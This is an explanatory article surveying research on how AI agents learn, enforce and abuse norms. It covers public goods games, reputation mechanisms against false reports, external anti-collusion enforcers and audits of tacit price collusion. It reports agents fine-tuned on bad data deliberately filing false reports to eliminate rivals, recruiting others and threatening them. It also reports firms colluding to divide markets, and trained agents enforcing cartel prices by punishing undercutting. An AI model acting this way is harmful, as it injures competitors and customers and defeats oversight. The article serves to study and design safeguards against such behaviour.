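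The researchers simulated groups of 100 members that followed this calculation and did no reinforcement learning. When members wrongly came to doubt that others would punish, groups with many silly rules that put little burden on members were more likely to survive. When the number of willing punishers really had fallen too low, those groups broke up faster, which spared their members further losses. But willing punishers lose a small amount of payoff in every encounter to show that they are willing. When that amount was 0.02, groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. With d at 0.95, a punisher loses this twenty times for each important encounter, or 0.4 in total, while a victim can gain at most 1.

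Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows and use only dark ones, though neither practice seems to make an arrow fly better. The village mocks the one man who uses bright feathers. An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching the Awá, and kept only the steps that improved the arrows, would break their rules without detecting the violation.

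### Hadfield's case for reading norms

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who worked on both studies of silly rules, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) against training AI models on people's collected preferences or on a document of written principles. A person joining an unfamiliar community could work out its norms by watching, without arriving with a list of them. Hadfield wants AI systems to have the same general ability, called *normative competence*. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines it as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust.

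Their main argument is that instructions are always incomplete. When a contract leaves a gap, people fill it from the norms and laws around them. Those have gaps too, so societies set up institutions, from councils of elders to courts, to decide which conduct is punishable. A written constitution is of limited use without such institutions, because somebody has to decide what a phrase like "due process" means in a particular case. Rules also change, as when a country makes seat belts compulsory.

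Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give the example of an AI agent that picks suppliers for a large retailer, with instructions to consider price, quality and reliability. The instructions don't cover what to do if people on social media accuse a supplier of not paying taxes, or if a lower court finds it guilty. A competent agent would have to know that a court's finding carries more weight than an online accusation, and predict whether other businesses will keep dealing with the supplier. The researchers also want such agents to help punish businesses that flout the law, by refusing to deal with them. If AI buyers replaced human ones and ignored violations, suppliers would have less reason to obey the law.

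However, not every current method relies on a fixed list of values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's recent constitution for its models distinguishes rules from judgement, and that a model trained to use judgement should in principle cope better with new circumstances. But an agent can't work out what a particular community currently punishes from judgement alone, so a developer might want it to have both judgement and a way to learn what is punished.

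A more serious objection is that a community's norms may be unjust. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might reach only harmful or "deeply unfair" norms. Suppose a town's shopkeepers shun anyone who serves a certain minority. An agent that detects the shunning, works out its cause and stops serving the minority meets the definition of normative competence.

Unjust norms can also outlast a community's support for them. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for machines trained on text such as old children's stories, which may contain outdated parenting norms. This favours Hadfield's approach if the agent keeps learning from current behaviour, but Vinitsky's frozen classifiers would go out of date just as the stories did.

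Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell have partial answers. They borrow the philosopher Adam Smith's idea of an *impartial spectator*, an imagined fair-minded observer who can condemn conduct that nobody actually blames. They also describe institutions that limit what smaller groups may do. Under American law, for example, a religious group can shun members who dress immodestly, but it can't abuse children. In a democracy, members can also change these institutions.

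These answers depend on a standard of fairness that an agent can't learn by observing who punishes whom. Some of that standard would have to come from the agent's training or from an outside institution, which brings back part of the approach that Hadfield criticises. The problem is worse for outsiders who can't punish. They don't show up as punishers in the record, so norms learned from it will tend to serve the members who can punish. If those members are AI systems, the outsiders could be people.

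### Telling a rule from a habit

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) tested whether prompted language models can learn a norm from being punished. Two agents running on a small OpenAI model discussed difficult exam questions and shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden norm. A newcomer that broke the norm got the reply "No response." and no explanation. The 48 norms were arbitrary, so that models couldn't already know them from training. One was to replace "because" with the invented word "brimble".

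Newcomers that could only look back over their last ten debates almost never followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet. They did much better with an added component that looked for a norm and edited their outgoing messages. Success still varied widely with the kind of norm and the model that ran the component.

The researchers then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the norm better copied more of them. In one case the norm only required a certain symbol, but the component wrote down a rule that also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Components that used information about which messages the group had rejected copied somewhat fewer habits.

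Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage. To test whether models do too, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of them, such as starting every answer with a sonnet. Most of the models kept copying, which left less room to follow the norm and answer the question. For Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. The word limit may explain some of that drop, since it also leaves less room for reasoning.

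A newcomer could test whether the triangle matters by leaving it out and seeing whether the others still reply. Reinforcement learning would reward such experiments when they worked, but Wynn and colleagues didn't update any weights, so their results can't show whether training would stop the copying. Vinitsky's trained agents had an easier task, because each agent's colour showed exactly the behaviour that mattered.

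### Who supplies the stakes?

In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge question how much such experiments can reveal about the norms that AI systems would form on their own. They define a *stake* as something an agent changes its behaviour to protect. Agents can maintain a norm only if they can affect one another's stakes, and in most experiments the researchers choose the stakes.

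Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for a norm. The group's behaviour must converge. The convergence must depend, now or earlier in its history, on members rewarding or punishing one another. And similar groups must be able to converge on different behaviour. Vinitsky's berry colours seem to pass, since different groups settled on different colours. Köster's taboo fails the third test because the experimenters chose it, although his agents learned to enforce it.

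A naming game by Ashery and colleagues (2025), which Anagnou and Salge describe, passes all three tests. Pairs of prompted agents from a population of 24 chose among ten names, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each population settled on one name, and the name varied between runs. But the agents were instructed to maximise their points, so one would expect them to converge from the payoffs alone. In a follow-up, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that chance matters less in large populations. Above a certain size, which depended on the model and the words on offer, every simulated population that reached agreement chose the same word.

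Outside the laboratory, agents rarely have a score. A purchasing agent may be told to "get a good deal" but also be trained to be helpful, including to the supplier's agent. Points games can't show which of these it would put first. In an experiment closer to this situation, Bito and colleagues (2026) had models vote on a question with no correct answer after hearing their peers argue for the other side. Five of the six models gave in more often when the others could hold the vote against them, for example because the ballot was not secret. This suggests that language models learn some sensitivity to disapproval in training. But a model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before, so Anagnou and Salge want researchers to measure what agents do.

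The criticism that designers supply the stakes is weaker against proposals to train agents in competition, where designers do so on purpose. But the agents stop receiving the training reward once they are deployed. According to Anagnou and Salge, they keep only a learned tendency to act as if it still mattered. After deployment, other agents can use sanctions to maintain a norm only if the trained agents still change their behaviour in response.

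## Can rivals be relied on to enforce the rules?

Competing agents are unreliable enforcers because each would rather leave the burden of punishing to the others, and because an agent can gain by accusing an innocent rival when the penalty removes a competitor. Keeping a record of each agent's past accusations limits the harm from false ones. An automatic enforcer outside the group has reduced collusion in simulated markets, but the agents in those experiments had not been trained to get around the enforcement.

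In most settings, punishers have to give something up and can't be certain who is guilty. Designers of trained agents have sometimes avoided both problems. Köster's agents earned a net reward for hitting offenders, and a visible mark showed who the offenders were. Most of the evidence on cases where punishers face these problems comes from prompted language models.

### Paying to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a *public goods game*, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the seven agents, so each token contributed returns only 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. An agent that keeps all its tokens ends the round with 15.4 more than if it had contributed them, and each of the others ends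 with 4.6 fewer.

Every round, the agents also choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target, and each token spent on a reward gives its target 1. Spending six tokens to punish a free-rider therefore takes 18 from it, which is more than it gained by free-riding. If it then starts contributing, every other member gains 4.6 tokens a round, including those that spent nothing on punishment. Enforcement is therefore itself a public good that agents can free-ride on, a problem known as the *second-order dilemma*.

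| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
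| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models (the o1 and o3-mini rows) contributed less than the others. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices and usually joined the group where nobody could punish it. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from a single run each, while the other models had five runs each.

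People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama's groups contributed as much as people did with almost no punishment, which suggests that they needed little enforcement. Since all seven agents were copies of one model, the experiment can't show how Llama agents would respond to a stranger that kept free-riding.

The gap between reasoning models and others may have closed since then. *CoopEval* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. However, one-off games provide little evidence about enforcement, because punishment benefits the punisher only if it changes what happens in later rounds.

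Some models punish readily, but with poor results. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve small open models in groups of four. The typical model's agents bought punishment in 97% of runs. The option to punish raises contributions in experiments with people, but here it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by about half of the amount agents could contribute. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. Punishment may have discouraged agents from contributing, or falling contributions may have led to more punishment. Several models also contributed nearly everything when nobody could punish, which left little room for punishment to raise contributions.

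The risk of retaliation can also keep agents from punishing others. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent running on the model Mixtral decided not to punish because doing so "may initiate a cycle of retaliation". It chose to watch the others' contributions for a few rounds first.

When groups of agents write their own rules, they seem to avoid this kind of punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents propose rules and vote on them. In 30 runs across three games, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. They preferred rules such as a minimum contribution or a 5% penalty for falling short, and relied on members to comply. An automated search that the researchers ran beforehand did find rules with paid punishment, which told agents to contribute everything and to spend a token punishing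 any agent that didn't. In a public goods game, groups with these rules scored about 0.47 on a measure of productivity, survival and good conduct, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own.

Agents in that game also had a selfish reason to punish. Every ten rounds, an overseer eliminated the poorest player. Punishing cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so the punisher gained 2 tokens on the target, whether or not the target had contributed.

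### Accusing innocent rivals

Ye and Steinhardt studied this temptation in their marketing, chatbot and fishery contests, where agents could report one another for breaking the written norms.

| Contest | Number of agents | How agents earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16, 32 or 64 | Each agent posts about its product, and each of 64 simulated users can vote for one post |
| Chatbots | 16, 32 or 64 | Two agents answer the same request, and the one that wins more of five simulated users' votes gets 1 point |
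| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Each agent takes up to 100 fish a round from a lake that can hold 3,000 |

The fishery is adapted from GovSim. All three contests ran for up to 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could report as many rivals as it liked, with a reason for each report. Agents saw a list of those removed but never learned who had accused whom.

Half the agents in every run were good and half were bad. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, for both. One kind of bad agent was fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of them about competition or reporting. The other three kinds were only prompted. One was told to win at all costs, another was told the same with a hint that reports could serve as weapons, and the third was explicitly told to use reports as weapons. The good agents were either fine-tuned on a matching set of good advice and secure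 code or given a friendly prompt.

In the simplest mechanism, any report removes its target immediately. In the marketing and chatbot contests, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Many of the false reports were probably deliberate, since only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. In rare cases, they also tried to recruit others to file reports, or threatened rivals. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B.

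This extends a known effect called *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated situations. These agents abused the reporting system when the contest gave them the opportunity, without needing to learn the behavior from the contest.

In the fishery, however, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports, and the mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. In the marketing setting, removing any rival frees up votes, but in the fishery an overfisher damages a stock that everyone depends on, so even a selfish agent has a particular reason to report overfishers.

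That explanation is incomplete, because removing an innocent fisher also leaves more fish for the rest. Fishery agents could also see every other agent's catch, whereas marketing agents saw only the most popular posts, so rule-breakers may have been easier to identify in the fishery. The shared stock also didn't stop agents prompted to win at all costs from making false reports, which eliminated most of the fishery's agents within three rounds.

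The rate of false reports stayed about the same whether 16, 32 or 64 agents took part. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that false reports may benefit the agents that make them at any level of competition, or that the models can't yet adjust their strategy to it. The arithmetic of the marketing contest supports the second explanation. If one of 16 agents disappears and the others share its votes equally, each gains about 7%, compared with less than 2% if there are 64 agents. An agent that calculated its advantage would therefore have had less reason to accuse a random rival in the larger group.

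### Making false reports less effective

Ye and Steinhardt compared this simplest mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others that check reports before acting on them.

The Checked mechanism passes every report to a small language model with 0.6 billion weights. This verifier reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the accuser's reason, and Checked removes the accused only if the verifier finds a definite violation. But every report requires a check, and an accuser that fails can try again without penalty. Suppose the verifier wrongly confirms one false report in ten. If its errors are independent, a rival that accuses the same innocent agent in all 15 rounds has a 79% chance of getting it removed.

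Backfire adds a penalty for false reports by removing the accuser when the verifier rejects its report. This stops repeated accusations, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation between 0 and 1 based on its record. A report adds the accuser's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target only when the score reaches 2/3. New agents start with a reputation of 2/3, so a single report from one of them is enough. After the check, the reputations of all the accusers change and the suspicion score returns to zero. An agent with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

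ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

The formula treats every newcomer as if it had filed two valid reports and one false one. Its weakness is that an agent can make up for false reports with valid ones, so an agent that files two valid reports for every false one keeps its reputation at 2/3 forever.

EscRepVote makes each false report count more than the last. It replaces f with 3(1 + 2 + … + f), so the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. Ye and Steinhardt also analyzed a fixed heavier penalty, in which every false report counts as 3.

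| Penalty for false reports | Reputation after 10 valid and 10 false reports | Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (RepVote) | 12/23 = 0.52 | 20 |
| Fixed heavier penalty | 12/43 = 0.28 | 60 |
| Escalating penalty (EscRepVote) | 12/178 = 0.07 | 330 |

An agent that files 340 reports could therefore include 113 false ones without falling below 2/3 under equal weights, but only 48 under the fixed penalty and 10 under the escalating one.

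The escalating penalty eventually makes honest agents' reports ineffective too. If an honest agent is wrong one time in ten, its reputation after 100 reports is 92/103 = 0.89 under equal weights but 92/258 = 0.36 under EscRepVote, and it keeps falling as the agent files more. Two such agents could still trigger a check together, but not alone. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so this problem had little time to develop. A longer-running system would probably need to stop counting old mistakes.

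### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by comparing the number of removed agents that had broken a norm with the number that had not. Random removal would score 1, and higher scores are better. The table shows two of the four kinds of bad agent.

| Contest | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
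| Marketing | Told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of contest and bad agent, and missed second place in the other by 0.01. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12, because the verifier skipped many of the reports from discredited agents.

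Backfire came first more often than any other mechanism, in five combinations. It did best against agents instructed to abuse reports, because they kept filing false reports and got themselves removed. But it had the lowest score of all, 0.72, in the chatbot contest with fine-tuned agents. A designer who knew that the bad agents would constantly make false accusations might choose Backfire, but EscRepVote would be safer without that knowledge.

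These rankings are fairly uncertain. Against fine-tuned marketing agents, EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the main experiment, which had eight runs per setting, and 3.40 in a separate comparison with four. In one chatbot setting, it scored 3.13 with a penalty factor of 3, 6.61 with a factor of 5, and 3.64 with a factor of 7. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this variation to chance.

The scores also depend on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge who broke a norm. Its verdicts on agents matched those of a more expensive judge 81–89% of the time, and it missed violations more often than it flagged ones that hadn't happened. Some reports that it counted as false may therefore have been accurate.

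A more serious limitation is that the contests did not train any of the agents. With reinforcement learning, an agent could try thousands of ways to get rivals removed and keep those that worked. Piche's greedy learner quickly found a false claim that fooled a much larger model, so a verifier with 0.6 billion weights would probably be easier to fool.

Agents could also learn to coordinate their accusations. Under EscRepVote, an agent whose only report was false has a reputation of 1/3, so two such agents can still trigger a check by accusing the same target. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis covers only a single accuser.

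EscRepVote, the paper's best mechanism for limiting abuse, might not be the best one for training. A false report reduces the accuser's future influence but not its reward, so training would teach agents that false reports stop working without directly penalizing them for making one. Backfire penalizes the accuser directly by removing it, but it would also teach honest agents to keep quiet about offenders unless they were nearly certain.

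### An enforcer outside the group

An enforcer that doesn't compete has no rivals to accuse. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested one in a simulated market where two prompted agents ran firms selling the same two products. The firms could compete in both products or divide the market, each taking a different one. The researchers scored this division from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

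The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the market and penalised firms that appeared to be colluding.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
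| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written ban made little difference on average. It appeared to help the Grok firms, but the GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced the average score for all six pairings of models, including those with models from different companies.

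Okamoto's purchasing agents, by contrast, mostly obeyed a written regulation even when breaking it was profitable. This may be because a purchasing agent can easily check whether a supplier has a certificate. Agents that divide a market may not recognise the violation, because two firms can gradually end up doing this through choices that each look like ordinary business.

The enforcement program uses fixed thresholds and contains no language model that an agent could persuade. It checks for signs such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output in step. A suspected firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension during which it can't produce anything. Warnings expire, and a firm can reduce its fines by competing again for two rounds. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended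 firms only 12 times.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same deterrence condition as the lake example, with the profit from colluding in place of the gain from overfishing. That condition explains why fines have to escalate. Even if the program fined every round of collusion, a 35% fine would cancel the gain only when collusion raised profits by less than about 54%. A 75% fine would be enough unless collusion quadrupled profits.

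The experiment can't show that the fines alone caused the improvement. Every round, agents under enforcement also received a notice that gave their status and explained how to recover from a penalty, while agents with the written ban got the same text each time. Regular feedback might have helped without any fines. A fourth condition with notices but no money at stake would separate the two effects.

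The collusion score may also be an unreliable measure of the program's effect, because the score and the program both depend on how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's market is. Agents that learned to avoid triggering the program would therefore tend to get better scores, even if they found another way to keep prices high. Average total profit fell from about $80,000 to $67,000, but part of that drop may be due to the fines themselves.

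Outside enforcement is also easier in this market than in many others, because every firm's output is a public number. A program can't recognise a deceptive advertisement by comparing output figures, and having a capable model read every post would be expensive, so Ye and Steinhardt use rivals to find violations. But in all their mechanisms except Naive, a verifier that doesn't compete makes the final decision. Having rivals search for violations and an outsider judge them seems more promising than giving both jobs to either one.

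Someone outside the group also has to keep the rules up to date. When Niranjani and colleagues changed their public goods game so that the pot shrank instead of growing, the fixed rules still made agents contribute and punish those that didn't. Groups under these rules then did worse than both groups that wrote their own rules and groups with no rules.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also propose using the sanctions to train models, but leave this for future work. Developers could fine-tune a model on its profits minus its fines, or have it imitate firms that complied. The thresholds in their program would matter even more in such training, because a model rewarded for profit after fines would do best by dividing the market as much as it could without crossing them.

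## When do competing agents collude, and how can anyone tell?

Competing agents may charge high prices because they are enforcing a cartel, because they misread the market, or because none of them has learned to undercut the others. Customers pay the same in each case, so no one can tell from prices alone whether the agents are colluding. A better test is to make one agent cut its price and see whether its rivals respond in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. In such tests, most language-model agents with cartel-like prices were not enforcing them. The exceptions were one prompted model and some small models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them.

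### What holds a cartel together

A *cartel* is a group of competitors that compete less, for example by keeping prices high, to share the profit a monopolist would earn. Each member can gain by charging slightly less and taking the others' customers, so a cartel lasts only if the other members punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. They can do this without an agreement, and economists then call it *tacit collusion*. Competition law may not cover tacit collusion, because the law targets agreements between people.

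Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied collusion in a standard pricing game. Two firms each pay 1 per unit and set a price every period. Customers drift towards the cheaper firm, and some buy nothing. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where xᵢ = exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25),

and its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. When both firms charge 1.473, neither can gain by changing only its own price, so this is the Nash price. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.925, the monopoly price, and each firm would then earn 51% more than at the Nash price. The *price index* measures where the average price p lies between the two:

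(p − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473).

Firms that charge the Nash price therefore score 0, and firms that charge what a monopolist would score 1. A price of 1.81 scores about 0.75, and prices above the monopoly level score more than 1. A *profit index* applies the same scale to profits.

### Evidence from learning algorithms and language models

Calvano and colleagues (2020) had reported collusion in this game between simple learning algorithms trained from scratch. The algorithms use *Q-learning*, which keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both firms charged last period. They often try random prices at first, then do so less and less. When Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of algorithms, the average price index was 0.73. If one firm cut its price, the other responded in the next period with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first firm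 lost money overall.

These algorithms cut their prices about as much after a rival raised its price as after a rival undercut them, even though a rival's higher price brings them customers. They seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices, and economists disagree about how to interpret such reactions. Whatever the reason, the response makes undercutting unprofitable, so the pairs meet the definition of a cartel.

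Fish and colleagues (2026) ran the game with prompted language models, including GPT-4. Each period, the agents saw the market's history and rewrote their own notes. They kept prices above the competitive level. Part of the evidence for punishment was a correlation between the firms' prices, with a firm tending to charge less after its rival did. The rest came from what the agents wrote and from restarting them with plans the researchers had planted.

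The correlation is weak evidence because a firm with no interest in punishing its rival would show it too. When a rival lowers its price, a firm usually earns the most by lowering its own somewhat as well. Tran and Yu showed this by running the same procedure with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and telling it that future profits did not count, which removed any reason to punish. The link between its price and its rival's previous price was 0.21, twice what Fish and colleagues had measured for GPT-4 with a similar prompt. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the GPT-4 agents may still have been enforcing their high prices.

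### Forcing a price cut

In their own test, which they call an audit, Tran and Yu copy a running market together with its agents, their histories and the random numbers that will determine their next answers. In one copy, they lower one agent's price for a single period, then let both copies continue. Since everything else is the same, any later difference comes from the price cut, apart from some randomness in how the models run.

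Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and in one copy the researchers make the first firm charge 1.63. If the second firm then charges 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the other, its response is

(1.81 − 1.63) / (1.81 − 1.63) = 1,

which is a full match. A response of 0 means that it ignored the cut. A firm that cared only about its current profit would respond by about 0.4, so only a larger response suggests punishment. The audit also adds up how much the undercutting firm gained or lost over the next several periods. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it exceeds that of a firm maximising its current profit and the cut doesn't pay.

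Another test of whether high prices are just a habit is to multiply every amount of money in the game by ten. This is like switching to a smaller currency unit, so a cartel's price index should stay the same, but it changed for most of the prompted models. The index for Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 0.85, close to the monopoly level, to −0.09. Its agents also barely responded to a rival's price cut. They had apparently been choosing reasonable-looking numbers that happened to be near the monopoly price in the original currency.

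A similar coincidence occurred in a simulated financial market, where traders who know an asset's value can form a cartel by trading less. A small model trained by self-play learned to use the asset value it was given as its order size. In a market with many other orders, this looked like a cartel, with an index of 1.18. In a market with half as much other trading, a model that did the same scored −1.62, far more competitive than the Nash equilibrium. Neither model reacted when a rival traded more.

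Of the prompted pricing models, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Under the procedure of Fish and colleagues, it matched a 10% cut in full, with a response of 1.01. But it settled at cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the Nash level. Profits alone would probably have led an observer to conclude that the model did not collude, even though it responded to the cut as a cartel member would.

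Tran and Yu then restored one of the two cartel-like sessions and changed the sentence stating the agent's goal so that only the current period's profit counted. The response fell to 0.40, about the same as for a firm interested only in current profit, although the agent's notes still contained a plan to match cuts. This suggests that GPT-5.2 had been matching cuts for the sake of future profits.

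What agents write does not reliably show whether they punish rivals. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs but did not retaliate when a rival cut its price.

### What agents learned from different rivals

Prompted models already have pricing habits. To see what a model learns from competition itself, Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Before this training, it charged far more than the monopoly price, earned 13% of the Nash profit and did not respond to its rival. Each training episode lasted 16 periods, and the training credited each price with that period's profit plus discounted profits from later periods.

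The researchers trained separate agents against three kinds of rival. The first was a copy of the agent. The second always charged the agent's price from the previous period. The third was a cheater, which normally charged the monopoly price but from the third period on undercut it by 10–25% about half the time. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by answering a cut with a price war, meaning a price at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's price.

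Afterwards, Tran and Yu paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and ran the audit. The table shows results for the first training run against each rival. The last column gives the undercutting firm's total gain from a 10% price cut, as a multiple of the profit a firm earns in one period at the Nash price.

| Rival in training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
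|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Repeats the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the agent learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.473. Its copy never systematically undercut it, so it had no reason to consider the copy's price. Cutting its own price lost money even though nobody punished the cut, because prices were already about as low as they could profitably go.

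The agent that trained against the price-copying rival learned to charge 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price. Any price cut it made during training won customers for only one period before the rival matched it, so the agent learned not to cut. But this rival never cut first, so the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to being undercut. When it played against a copy of itself, either firm could have undercut the other without consequences. All three training runs gave this result.

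Agents trained against the cheater also charged 2.00 when paired with copies of themselves, but they matched each other's price cuts. They had learned to do this because it exploited the cheater well. After a cut, the cheater went back to the monopoly price at least part of the time, so an agent that copied the low price one period late often undercut it. Between copies, the same habit worked as punishment for price cuts.

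The two kinds of agent charged the same price and earned the same profit, but only one kind enforced that price. Tran and Yu also put one of each in the same market, where both again charged 2.00. When the researchers cut the price of the agent trained against the price-copying rival, the cheater-trained agent matched the cut, and the cut lost 0.49. When they cut the cheater-trained agent's price, the other agent did not respond, and the cut gained 0.40. The audit could therefore identify the enforcer even when both firms charged the same price.

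Whether agents collude also depends on how much of the future their training rewards cover. When Tran and Yu credited each price with only the current period's profit, agents trained against either scripted rival ended up near the Nash price. A designer could use such short-term rewards to discourage cartels, but they would also discourage any other behavior whose benefits come later.

### How strong the enforcement was

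The enforcement was weak, and simple arithmetic can show why. Suppose two firms charge 2.00 and each always copies the other's previous price. If one firm cuts its price for one period, the lower price then alternates between them. That firm gains in periods when it is cheaper and loses in periods when its rival is. The demand formula gives the size of these gains and losses, again in units of one period's Nash profit.

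| Size of cut | New price | Gain in the first period | Loss when the rival copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.96 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 1.90 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

A 20% cut gains hardly more profit than a 10% cut but loses twice as much once the rival copies it. Cuts of up to 5% are profitable even though the rival copies them, partly because the starting price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price. A 10% cut is close to breaking even. Its loss comes one period after its gain, so it loses money only if the firm values next period's profit at more than about 91% of this period's.

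The nine cheater-trained runs fit this picture. In seven, the pairs of copies held high prices and matched a 10% cut in full. The cut lost money in four of those seven, narrowly in two, and made money in the other three. In the remaining two runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below, although the agents had behaved much like the rest during training. Nine runs are too few to say how common enforcement would be; the 95% confidence interval is 14% to 79%. Among other small models trained against the same cheater, three of nine pairs enforced a high price.

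None of the language models learned on its own to start a price war, though doing so would have earned about 5% more than matching a cheating rival's price cuts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that an agent tries, and the nine agents each tried a price war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. Matching was easier to discover, perhaps because the rival's last price appears in the prompt and language models tend to copy numbers they see there.

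Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the price war itself. The agent learned to use price wars in all four runs, but in three of them its copies started one only in situations like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. Q-learning algorithms, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience. Agents that explore more or train for longer than these small models might therefore enforce collusion much more harshly.

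### Choosing training partners

These results complicate the case for teaching agents to reciprocate. Agents trained with LOLA or Advantage Alignment often learn something like tit-for-tat. In the pricing game, tit-for-tat between sellers keeps prices high for buyers. Ordinary self-play, which taught Piche's language models to be greedy, led to nearly competitive prices in that game. A training partner that produces good behavior within a group can therefore produce bad results for people outside it, so a developer has to decide whose interests the cooperation should serve.

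A developer who wants agents to compete on price should be wary of both scripted rivals. Agents trained against the price-copying rival learned never to undercut, and those trained against the cheater learned to punish undercutting. The developer should also test the finished agents in situations that never arose in training. The agents trained against the price-copying rival had never seen a rival cut its price first, so their training scores could not show how they would respond.

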